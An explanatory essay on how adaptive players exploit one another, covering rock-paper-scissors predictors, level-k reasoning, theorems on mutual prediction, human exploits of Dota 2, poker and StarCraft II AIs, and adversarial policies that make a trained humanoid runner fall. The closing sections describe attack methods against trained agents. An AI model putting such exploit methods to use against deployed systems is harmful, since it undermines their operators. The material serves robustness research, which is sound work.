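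How much a predictor can win also depends on the learner's rule. In a match of 1,000 throws, Ann can take nearly 1,000 points from Bob if he uses fictitious play or always chooses the throw that would have beaten her last one. If he uses Hedge, she can expect to win at most about 94, even if she knows his odds before every throw. Bob's play may still cycle for the whole match under Hedge, but neither Ann nor a weaker opponent can expect to win more than that by exploiting the cycle.

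## What happens when each player models the other's reasoning?

Iocaine Powder allowed for opponents who anticipated its throws, and chose how many steps ahead to reason by checking what had worked so far. A player can also try to work out directly how many steps ahead the opponent is reasoning, but this is much harder than spotting a habit if the opponent is trying to work out the same thing about the player.

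### Level-k reasoning

Game theorists describe this kind of reasoning with level-k models. A level-0 player does something simple without thinking about the opponent, such as always throwing rock. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on:

| Level | Expects the opponent to throw | Throws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Rock |
| 1 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors |
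| 3 | Scissors | Rock |
| 4 | Rock | Paper |

The throws repeat every three levels, so Ann wins if she is one level above Bob, loses if she is two above and ties if she is three above. If Bob is at level 1, for example, she wins with scissors at level 2 but loses with rock at level 3. Thinking further than Bob is therefore no advantage in itself. Ann has to guess where he will stop and go one level higher.

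In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mix of all the lower levels, rather than assuming that the opponent is exactly one level below. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob is at level 0 and a 60% chance that he is at level 1. Scissors would earn her an average of 0.2 points and paper 0.4, so she throws paper, just as a level-1 player would. Scissors is better only if she thinks the chance that Bob is at level 1 is more than two thirds.

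In a repeated game, Ann can use Bayes' rule to estimate Bob's level from his throws. Say she starts with equal odds on levels 0, 1 and 2, and assumes that Bob makes the throw for his level 80% of the time and each of the other two throws 10% of the time. If he throws paper, the probability of level 1 rises from one third to 80%. If he throws paper again, it rises to 97%, and Ann can confidently throw scissors.

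Estimating Bob's level works well for Ann if he stays at one level. But if he is estimating her level too, he will soon expect scissors and switch to rock, just as she has become sure he will play paper. She could try to model how he makes his estimates, but he could do the same to her, and they would then have the same regress over learning rules instead of throws.

### How much each further level adds

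*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulated agents that differed only in how many levels of their opponent's reasoning they could model. A zero-order agent keeps a running estimate of how often its opponent makes each throw, and plays the best response to it. A first-order agent also works out what a zero-order agent would do in the opponent's place. A second-order agent also predicts what a first-order agent would do, and so on up to the fourth order.

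None of the agents is told its opponent's order. Each one tracks the accuracy of its predictions and relies on those that have worked, much as Iocaine Powder did. It gains confidence in a higher-order prediction only when its lower-order predictions for that throw were wrong, which makes it less likely to overestimate a simple opponent.

The agents also had a learning speed between 0 and 1. An agent with speed 0 never changes its estimates, while one with speed 1 considers only the latest throw. De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent one order lower, at every combination of speeds, and averaged 500 matches of 20 throws for each combination:

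- First-order agents beat zero-order agents at any learning speed above about 0.1, and won almost every throw when both sides learned fast.
- Second-order agents beat first-order agents by slightly less.
- Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order agents. Those that learned quickly even lost on average to some that learned slowly.
- Fourth-order agents had no advantage over third-order agents, and the faster learner tended to win.

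Rock-paper-scissors allows only three different predictions, but that doesn't fully explain why the benefits of deeper modelling ran out. De Weerd and colleagues tried a version with five moves, each of which beats one other move and loses to one, and third-order reasoning still added little. The results were similar in a bidding game where each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and spends one per round, with the higher token winning. One possible reason is that a second-order agent switches between several predictions, and a deeper model has to work out which one it is currently following.

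The simulations also show that fast adaptation can be a weakness. A zero-order agent with a learning speed of 1 always plays whatever beats the opponent's last throw, so a first-order agent can predict it perfectly. A slower zero-order agent often sees little difference between its options, and its choice then depends on small details of its estimates that the opponent can't easily reproduce. Faster learning helped most clearly between third- and fourth-order agents, where neither side had a better model of the other.

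### People against programs that learn their habits

People can also model their opponents, but only to a limited extent. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) recruited 194 undergraduates and later excluded two. Each student played 300 rounds against one of eight bots, with ten seconds to choose each throw, and knew nothing about how the bot worked.

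Every bot looked for one kind of habit in the student's throws and played whatever beat the throw it predicted. The simplest bots kept three counts, such as how often the student repeated a throw, switched to the throw that beats it or switched to the throw that loses to it. Bots of medium complexity kept nine counts, such as the same three split by whether the student had just won, lost or tied. The most complex bots kept 27, such as how often the student made each throw after each pair of earlier throws.

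| Counts kept | Number of bots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | People beat both |
| 9 | 3 | People beat one and roughly tied with two |
| 27 | 3 | All three beat people |

Against the two simplest bots, 39 of the 47 students won more rounds than they lost. Against the two strongest, only 8 of the 46 students won at least as many rounds as they lost. The average margin ranged from about 50 rounds in the students' favor to about 50 in the bot's. If both sides had thrown at random, a single match would typically have ended with a difference of about 14 rounds.

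Ann could beat the simplest kind of bot by keeping track of which of her three habits (repeating, moving up or moving down) is currently the most common. If she has mostly repeated her throws, the bot predicts that she will repeat again. After she throws rock, it plays paper, and she can win by moving down to scissors. Once she has moved down often enough, the bot starts to predict that, and she wins by moving up instead. Later she can go back to repeating. To do the same against a bot with 27 counts, she would have to keep track of her most common throw in nine separate situations.

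The students who won may not have reasoned about the bot's method. They may have just tried things and repeated whatever worked. The researchers also note that the complex bots may have been hard to beat because people had trouble processing the patterns rather than remembering them. They suggest displaying the bot's strategy on screen throughout the match to separate the two explanations.

The strongest bots were still crude, since each used a single method and couldn't detect when someone had countered it. A program that kept the same 27 counts could have predicted nearly all of their throws. Throwing at random would also have held the bots to a tie on average, but most students evidently couldn't do it or didn't try. In this experiment, people who could adapt lost to an opponent whose method never changed, because they couldn't work out the counter in 300 rounds.

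### Can two learners predict each other?

The bots never modelled the students' attempts to outwit them. The classic paper *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that two players who both learn as well as possible eventually predict each other accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

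- The same game repeats for ever, and both players see every move.
- Each player knows their own payoffs, but not necessarily the other's.
- Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule and always plays the best response to them.
- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using.

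A grain of truth is enough for learning, as a game of matching pennies shows. Suppose Ann is trying to match Bob's coin, Bob's strategy involves no randomness, and Ann gives that strategy a starting probability of one in a thousand. Each round, she predicts the side she thinks is more likely. Whenever she is wrong, she can rule out strategies that made up at least half of the remaining probability. She never rules out Bob's actual strategy, so she can be wrong at most nine times.

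Now suppose Bob learns in the same way, and both care only about winning the current round. Ann plays the side she expects from Bob, and Bob plays the opposite of what he expects from Ann. If the coins match, Bob predicted wrongly, and if they differ, Ann did. In every round, therefore, one of them is wrong, and after 19 rounds at least one has made ten mistakes. So they can't both have given the other's strategy a probability of one in a thousand. The same argument works for any positive probability if the match is long enough.

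A player's best response often falls outside the set of strategies that the opponent considered possible. Some small sets avoid this problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent is using, the best response is also in the set. But as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the best response is no longer in the set once tit-for-tat is added.

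### Why prediction and best response conflict

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this difficulty is common. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the result covers repeated games like matching pennies, where no single move is always best and it helps to know what the opponent will do. No set of strategies for such a game can meet all of these conditions:

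1. The players can learn to predict any strategy in the set.
2. The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
3. For every strategy that randomises, the set contains one without randomness that only makes moves the first would make with at least some minimum probability.
4. Each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

Nachbar's theorem shows that these conditions cannot all hold together, although each sounds reasonable. If Bob can learn a wide range of simple patterns, we would expect Ann to be able to use those patterns too, and to have a good response among them.

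Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from the different assumption that players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose a match on heads is worth 1.03 points to Ann instead of 1, and Bob doesn't know this. She has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, which requires her to believe that Bob will play heads with probability of about 49.63%. If her estimate is any higher, she will certainly play heads, and if it is any lower, she will certainly play tails.

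When small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution are added to the payoffs, the chance that two actions have exactly the same expected payoff is zero, so perfectly rational players never randomise. If Bob learned to predict Ann, he would exploit her. She would see this and change her play, which would make his prediction wrong. Foster and Young showed that in some games this continues whatever learning rule the players use, and the players' predictions are far from the truth a positive fraction of the time.

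These results help explain why play doesn't always settle down when players adapt to each other. Two excellent predictors can keep making each other's predictions wrong forever. But both theorems concern players who choose the best response to their beliefs, or very nearly the best. Players who use Hedge randomise deliberately, and in a zero-sum game their average play approaches equilibrium even if neither ever predicts the other. The theorems also rule out only mutual prediction between two strong players, so one of them may still predict a weaker opponent very well.

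### A formal escape

If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, neither ever makes a move, because each is waiting for the other. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

A program can query an oracle about whether some program will output heads with a probability above, say, 50%. The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is higher or lower, but may answer at random if it is exactly 50%. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A player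 in matching pennies should also randomize evenly against an opponent who can predict everything except a coin flip.

Programs with access to the same oracle can follow any strategy an ordinary computer could, and can also play best responses to beliefs about all such programs. Each player's beliefs can therefore contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses.

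Players who also don't know the rules of the game may never try a move they believe would be disastrous, and so never find out if that belief is wrong. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling. Each player randomly picks one possible explanation of what is going on, with odds that match its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that explanation were true, and then picks again. The players then explore enough for play to approach an equilibrium.

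Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply best-respond to their beliefs. They write that the earlier work did not fully state or prove one.

The solution avoids the impossibility results. It breaks the third of Nachbar's conditions because some random strategies in the set have no deterministic counterpart. One of them goes through a list of all programs and, in each round, avoids the move that the next program would make. Every deterministic program therefore makes, at some point, a move that this strategy would never make. Foster and Young's argument fails because the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary amounts in this setting, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs so that two moves have exactly equal values.

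In practice, the most doubtful assumption is that all the players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real players, though they speculate that it might roughly describe people from the same culture. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually become as accurate as one likes, but it can't tell when they are accurate enough. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes the solution as "purely theoretical". The solution shows that mutual prediction is logically possible but gives no reason to expect two real opponents to achieve it.

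### Prediction as a contest of computing power

These theorems treat the players as equals, with no limit on how much they can calculate. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard asked what happens when one side can calculate much more than the other. His game is equivalent to matching pennies. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1, and the predictor wins if the digits match.

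Suppose the evader's program never takes longer than some known time limit, which may increase from round to round. Hibbard describes a predictor that eventually wins every round against any such evader:

1. In round *n*, list every possible program up to *n* digits long.
2. Run each one up to the time limit, using the predictor's own past choices as input.
3. Discard any program whose output doesn't match what the evader has actually done.
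4. Take the first program left on the list and copy its next choice.

From some round onwards, the list includes the evader's actual program, which always matches the evader's moves. Programs ahead of it may cause wrong predictions, but the predictor discards each one after its first mistake. Since there are only finitely many of these, the predictor eventually stops making errors. An evader with the same advantage can win by running this method and choosing the opposite digit. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing power.

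No one could build this predictor, because by round 400 it would have to run more than 10<sup>120</sup> programs. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations. He therefore also ran experiments with simple programs that learned from tables of the opponent's past behaviour. The winner of each round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one, and over a broad range of settings one side ended up with everything. This shows that a small lead can grow when winning brings more resources, which the rules of the experiment guaranteed. To apply the result to an economic or military contest, one would have to show that better predictions bring more computing power there too.

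### Does this restore a single scale of strength?

Hibbard's theorem shows that, with a large enough advantage in computing power, some program beats every opponent below the limit, but not that every program with that advantage does. A supercomputer that always chooses 0, for example, is easy to predict. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out cycles, which couldn't occur if the player with more computing power always won, because players could then be ranked by how much they can calculate.

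Computing power helps only if players can use it to predict their current opponent. In experiments, most students lost to bots that used a table of 27 counts, though a human brain can do far more than such a table. In the Waseda tournament, a neural network lost to a program that updated far less often. Hibbard's result gives no guarantee when the two sides have similar resources, so cycles among such players remain possible.

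Even in theory, the scale has no highest level. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) studies matching pennies between programs that always finish their calculations, and proves that the game has no equilibrium. Whatever mix of programs the evader picks from, the predictor can store a long enough list of them to cover, say, 99% of the probability. It predicts using the first program on the list until a prediction is wrong, then moves on to the next. Unless the evader drew one of the programs left out, the predictor makes a limited number of mistakes and wins every round after that. The evader can use the same method in reverse. Brand and Dowe compare this to a game where the player who names the highest number wins. Every player can be beaten, but this doesn't require a cycle, since there may always be a stronger player.

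Measuring a player's position on this scale is also awkward. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, discuss rating predictors by the growth rate of the running times of the opponents they can defeat. Growth rates can be converted into a score in several ways, and Alexander and Hibbard describe Hibbard's original choice as somewhat arbitrary.

### Why a random player escapes

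A player who flips a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. Both Hibbard's theorem and Brand and Dowe's concern programs whose moves follow from their code and the history of play. Coin flips don't depend on either, so the predictor can't predict them. In Hibbard's experiments, adding more random choices stopped either side from taking all the resources.

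The randomness has to be real, or at least too hard for the opponent to predict. A pseudo-random generator is a program that turns a short seed into a long sequence, so Hibbard's predictor would eventually find it. Tim Dierks did this on a small scale when he reconstructed the random number generator in the 1999 rock-paper-scissors contest. A well-designed generator with a secret 128-bit seed is much safer, because trying every seed would mean checking about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> of them.

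A player who only breaks even can't complete a cycle, and flipping a coin to choose moves protects a player only if the game is simple. In matching pennies, anyone can work out the right odds, so the only skill left is prediction. In poker, good play requires knowing which hands to bluff with and how often, and being unpredictable doesn't make up for lacking that knowledge. A poker player who picks moves with equal odds will lose heavily.

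## How did human players learn to beat game AIs that did not change?

Some fixed policies are unbeatable, but nobody can compute one for games as large as no-limit poker or the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Any program that plays these games probably has weaknesses, and whether people find them depends partly on how long the program stays the same. Between 2017 and 2019, AIs for all three games competed against some of the world's best players. Some of these AIs changed overnight during an event, while others stayed the same throughout.

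### A Dota 2 bot that changed every few days

In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Some tournaments include one-on-one games, which a player can win by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI trained a bot for one-on-one games by self-play and brought it to The International, the game's biggest tournament, in August 2017. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) gives a day-by-day account.

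On Monday the bot played three current or former professionals and beat two of them 3–0. The third, Pajkatt, won one game out of three by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when an enemy casts spells nearby, and its owner can spend them to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but in training it had only faced opponents with items from a list the developers had drawn up, and none of them had bought a wand early.

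The developers added Pajkatt's items to the list and kept training. By Thursday the bot had learned to cast spells out of its opponent's sight, which stops the wand from gaining charges. The developers hadn't known about this rule, and one of the bot's opponents pointed out what it was doing.

More self-play didn't always help right away. On Wednesday, three hours before the next match, the developers noticed that the latest version lost a lot of health at the start of each game. It had learned to bait the bots it trained against into attacking too aggressively. The developers used Monday's version for the opening and the new version for the rest of the game, and this combination beat Arteezy, one of the world's top players, 10–0. Further training later taught the bot to counter this tactic, which fixed the opening.

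The three players who faced the bot on Monday had all predicted that Sumail, a top one-on-one player, would work out how to beat it. On Thursday he lost to the newest version six times in a row and called it unbeatable. He then played Wednesday's version and won two games out of three.

A day of training may have removed the weaknesses that Sumail found in the older version, but nine games are too few to be sure. Even if the two versions had been equally hard to beat, there would have been a one in twelve chance that both of his wins came in the last three games. He had also just practised for six games against a very similar opponent. Friday's version won 60% of its games against Thursday's, which suggests that a day of training made a modest difference, at least when the bots played each other.

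OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot, and they played more than 1,000 games, trying to beat it by any means they could. Three methods worked:

- **Luring creeps:** Creeps are computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base. Players got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared, and ran around the map with dozens of them in pursuit until the bot's tower eventually fell.
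- **Buying speed:** Two cheap items made a player much faster than the bot at the start. The player could get an early kill, then use the lead to get a second.
- **Attacking at once:** Several players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five difficult spells in quick succession. These players had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, while 58% of all players were below 3,000.

The third method took great skill, but the other two mostly required an idea that hadn't come up in the bot's training. Not every strange idea worked. One player tried to distract the bot by rushing it with a courier, a unit that normally delivers items, and lost.

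OpenAI thought it could fix each of these problems the same way it had dealt with the early wand. But it expected this approach to fail in the full five-on-five game, where unusual situations are so common that a program has to cope with ones it has never seen.

### OpenAI Five and the Arena

OpenAI's five-on-five program, OpenAI Five, lost two games against professional teams at The International a year later. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. After another eight months of training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training, and reported that the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one. These games used the latest rules, which the old version hadn't trained on, so the figure somewhat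 exaggerates the progress.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the developers modified the program more than 20 times during ten months of training, either to improve it or to keep up with changes to the game. Each time, they transferred what the old network had learned to the new one instead of starting again.

After losing, the OG player N0tail said his team would win at least one game if they played five more. With 50 games, he thought they would win "very very reliably". Irpan, who quoted the interview in a blog post, expected somebody to find a trick the program couldn't handle once enough people had tried.

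OpenAI tested this idea a few days later in the Arena, a four-day event in which anyone could play OpenAI Five online. The program did not learn from these games. On Reddit, OpenAI team member nadipity relayed a colleague's explanation that they had exported a "frozen model" a few days earlier. The program's network had a memory, so it could respond to what its opponents had done earlier in the same game, but that memory did not carry over to the next game.

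Berner and colleagues reported these results:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Teams that played | 3,193 |
| Games | 7,257 |
| Wins for OpenAI Five | 7,215 |
| Wins because the other team abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| Losses for OpenAI Five | 42 |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 |

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of all games, including abandoned ones, and 99.0% of the games that both sides finished. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* says that the first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

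One team won ten games in a row with the same strategy, which ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes:

1. Avoid large fights, which OpenAI Five was very good at, and attack along a separate path.
2. Kill the enemy creeps before they reach the base. Buildings take much less damage when no creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five had trouble destroying them.
3. Use invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack buildings and escape.
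4. Buy items that do extra damage to buildings, and quickly destroy the main building once it is exposed. The program was slow to defend it.

This streak is what one would expect against an opponent that did not change. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that every team faced the same version, so teams could repeat whatever had succeeded. Luck can't plausibly explain the streak, because even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

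Yet at least 24 of the other 28 winning teams won only once, since the 28 had at most 32 wins between them. Players openly discussed the program's weaknesses in Reddit threads and on chat servers set up for the purpose, so secrecy does not explain why so few teams won repeatedly. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against bots programmed by hand. The players who won had an average rating of 6,500, so carrying out a winning plan probably took a lot of skill.

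Shared knowledge also seems to have helped less than one might expect. According to WIN.gg, three teams won in the first 1,000 games, and another 26 won for the first time in the remaining 6,257, or about four per thousand. That rate is only slightly higher than at the start, and so few teams won that the difference could be chance.

But most teams had little opportunity to learn. The average team played just 2.3 games, and people abandoned 43% of all games. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies that they played about six games each, far fewer than the 50 that N0tail had in mind. The 99.4% win rate therefore mostly measures how OpenAI Five did against teams that had barely played it, while the streak of ten shows how vulnerable it was to a skilled team that had found a good method.

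OpenAI retired the program after the Arena, so nobody found out how quickly its developers could have countered that method. Brockman said that training could teach it to deal with invisibility but could not fix the parts its developers had written by hand, such as the rules for buying items. Berner and colleagues later trained a new version from scratch with about a fifth of the computing power, and it beat the Arena version in more than 98% of games. The new version also learned by playing against itself, so it might still have had the weakness that let one team win ten games in a row.

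### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Two years before the Arena, Libratus had faced opponents with much more time to study it. In January 2017, four poker professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the program over 20 days. They shared $200,000 in prize money, with larger shares for those who did better against Libratus. Aupperlee reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that they spent hours every night searching the day's hands for weaknesses.

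Libratus still won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand and beat each of the four players individually. A big blind is a bet that one player has to make before seeing any cards.

The program's main weakness came from the simplified game it had solved in advance, which included only some bet sizes. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that if an opponent bet any other amount, the program could round it to the nearest included size. Rounding $101 to $100 is harmless, but rounding $150 to $100 or $200 could be costly.

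For example, suppose there is $100 in the pot and Ann bets $150 on the last round, either with an excellent hand or as a bluff that will lose if Bob calls. If Bob calls 40% of the time, her bluffs break even, because she wins $100 60% of the time and loses $150 the other 40%. For a $200 bet, the break-even calling rate is 33%. If Bob treats her $150 bet as $200 and calls only a third of the time, each bluff earns her about $17 on average.

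In the last two betting rounds, Libratus avoided this problem by calculating a new response during the hand to the exact amount that the opponent had bet. In the first two rounds, it mostly relied on the strategy it had computed in advance, and rounded. The professionals could look for bet sizes that it rounded badly, but a part of the program called the self-improver looked for them too:

1. At the end of each day, it found the bet sizes that the professionals had used most in the first betting round.
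2. It chose those that were both common and far from any size in the existing strategy.
3. Overnight, it computed a response to each of them, using the same equilibrium methods as before.
4. In the morning, it added the responses whose calculations had progressed far enough.

Each night, Libratus worked on the three most important gaps in its strategy, though large ones sometimes took longer. The professionals' bets had effectively identified these gaps. Computing responses to every possible bet in advance would have taken far too long, but it was feasible to do so for the few sizes that strong players kept choosing.

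Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided modeling the professionals to exploit their mistakes, because doing so would have left Libratus open to exploitation itself. Sandholm told Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, that the danger comes when the opponent changes strategy. The professionals changed strategy every day, so a model of one day's play might have been wrong by the next.

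Repairing a gap is much less risky, because a better response to a $150 bet is useful against anyone who makes one. Some of Libratus's repairs, however, assumed that opponents would use only the new bet size, an approach Brown and Sandholm call riskier and even exploitative. The program used these repairs only against players who chose that size most of the time.

The professionals thought that the repairs made a difference. Dong Kim told Aupperlee that they were "literally one step behind Libratus every day". But he said this could be either because Libratus had patched the weakness they planned to attack or because it had never been a weakness. In the second case they had misread the results, which is easy in poker because luck has such a large effect.

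Nobody played a match with the self-improver turned off, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Tests against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier poker program, suggest that Libratus's calculations during the hand were a big part of its strength. The strategy computed in advance lost to that program by 0.008 big blinds per hand, within the margin of error. With these calculations added, Libratus won by 0.063. It might therefore have beaten the professionals without the self-improver, though its margin might have shrunk as they learned.

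### AlphaStar and MaNa

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. TLO was not playing his usual faction. MaNa was among the world's strongest players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that their opponents came from a league of agents that had trained against one another. DeepMind drew the agents without replacement, so a player who learned something about one agent faced a different one in the next game.

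MaNa said afterwards that he had realised how much of his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. The agents used different strategies in almost every game. Each agent had a fixed policy, but MaNa never got to play the same one twice.

In January 2019 MaNa played one more game, this time live, and won. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, he found a way to exploit a "blatant failure" by the program to manage its units sensibly. The program was a new prototype that DeepMind had trained for only seven days. Unlike the earlier agents, which could see all visible units at once, it had to move a camera around the map as a person does.

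MaNa needed only one game to find this weakness, so practice against this particular agent can't explain his win. He may have learned something about AlphaStar in general from his five earlier losses. The prototype may also have been weaker. DeepMind says that agents with a camera were almost as strong as the others in its own tests, but one that had trained for a week could still have had a serious weakness. One win isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

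Later that year, a new version played on StarCraft II's public online ladder, which matches players by rating. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) reports that it ranked above 99.8% of active players, with limits on how fast it could act. This time the training league included exploiter agents, whose only purpose was to find the main agents' weaknesses.

The ladder was an easier test than the Arena in one respect. AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents had little reason to study it or warn each other about its habits. MaNa, who knew what it was, said that as a professional "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". The ranking shows that AlphaStar could beat nearly everyone it played, but not how it would have done against a team like the one that won ten games in the Arena.

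### The program and its developers

None of the Dota 2 or StarCraft II programs learned between games by itself, but the one-on-one Dota 2 bot and its developers together did adapt. After Pajkatt beat the bot on Monday, people at OpenAI worked out why he had won and changed the training, which affected how the bot played on Thursday. The change also made the bot harder to beat for players who had never met Pajkatt.

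For people trying to learn how to beat such a combination, the important limit is how much they can play before it changes:

| Contest | Play against one version before a change |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa | One game |
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot against professionals | About ten games |
| Libratus | One day, or about 6,000 hands |
| OpenAI Five in the Arena | 7,257 games, with no change |

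The longest winning streak came in the Arena, the one contest where the AI never changed. This fits the idea that people beat strong programs mainly when they can play the same version repeatedly, but four contests in three different games are not enough to prove it. The Arena also had by far the most players, so someone was most likely to find a winning method there whether or not OpenAI changed the AI.

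A public contest can test whether people learn to beat an unchanging AI only if they can respond to what it does. The Decoder's article *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals and beat every human finalist, despite a 600,000-yen prize for anyone who could both beat it and finish first. This contest couldn't test such learning, because each competitor worked on the problems separately and understanding how the AI behaved wouldn't have helped anyone beat it.

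Developers can be slow to update a program, and they sometimes have good reasons to leave it alone. OpenAI's team didn't update OpenAI Five during the Arena because they expected only a small improvement and didn't think it was worth the technical risk of any change. In the weeks before the OG match, training had become unstable, and they had to undo many recent changes and return to an earlier version. Even if they had added the Arena games to the training data, those games would have had little effect among the millions that the program played against itself. To counter the strategy that won ten games in a row, they would probably have had to notice it and design training around it, as they did with Pajkatt's wand.

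Libratus depended less on its developers during play than the Dota 2 bot did. Brown and Sandholm knew before the match that the program would round some bets badly, so they wrote a procedure to find and repair the worst cases automatically. If the professionals had found a weakness unrelated to bet sizes, this procedure would not have fixed it, and the developers would have had to step in.

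## Was the beaten AI predictable, or did it misjudge the position?

A player can lose because its opponent knows what it will do next, or because it misjudges the situation. A player who always throws rock loses to paper because it is predictable, and throwing at random would solve the problem. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot lost to Pajkatt because it misjudged fights against a player with a magic wand. Choosing at random between several ways of fighting would not have helped, because the bot should have avoided those fights.

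A blind spot is a class of situations that a system evaluates wrongly, whether or not anyone can predict its next move. Suppose Bob has three moves. He rates his chance of winning at 90% with move A or B and 40% with move C, but in fact A and B always lose and C always wins. If he chooses between A and B, he loses every time, whatever odds he uses and even if his opponent can't predict his choice. Picking all three moves with equal odds would let him win a third of the time, but doing this in every position would make him play worse in the ones he judges correctly.

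Throwing at random fails in the same way for a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't know that the opponent can also play the well.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the two weaknesses apart:

| Question | Predictable player | Player with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exploiter need to foresee the next move? | Yes | No |
| Does playing more randomly reduce the losses? | Yes | No, if the player still picks among moves it wrongly rates highly |
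| Does the exploit work on separately trained systems? | Only if they share the habit | Often, if their training left the same error |
| Does searching further ahead help? | Not if the opponent can predict the result of the search | Yes, if the search gets far enough to reveal the mistake |

In rock-paper-scissors, both players move at once, so an exploiter has to predict the opponent's move. In Go, perfect moves would be unbeatable even if everyone could predict them. A player who loses from a winning position has therefore made a bad move, though prediction may have helped the opponent set it up. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a program that looks for such mistakes without training an opponent. It searches directly for settings in which a given agent goes wrong.

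Playing more randomly helps when the alternatives are as good as the player's habit. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together in a cramped kitchen. One trained player assumed that the two would always move around each other clockwise, and a partner who did not follow this convention could leave both stuck. Moving anticlockwise works just as well, so a player who sometimes tried it would probably get past.

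Results from trying an exploit on other systems are harder to interpret. Separately trained systems can share a habit, as people share a slight preference for rock in rock-paper-scissors, so the exploit may work on them even without a blind spot. It may also fail on them because the blind spot is unique to the original system. An exploit that works on other systems suggests a blind spot mainly when it is hard to see how they could all have picked up the same arbitrary habit.

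Search lets a program revise its initial evaluation of a position by looking some moves ahead. But the same faulty evaluation usually guides the search, so the program can still misjudge the position after a long search.

### The masked runner

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The attacker played the blocker, and the runner's policy stayed fixed. The attacker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had.

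The attacker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. The attacker won 86% of games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. The runner could usually cope with strange opponents, since a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. The attacker had found particular positions that made the runner fall.

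Gleave and colleagues then made a masked version of the runner. Wherever the blocker really was, the masked runner's input showed it in a typical starting position. These are the blockers' win rates:

| | Runner that sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Attacker** | 86% | 1% |

As one would expect, the masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker. But it beat the attacker 99% of the time.

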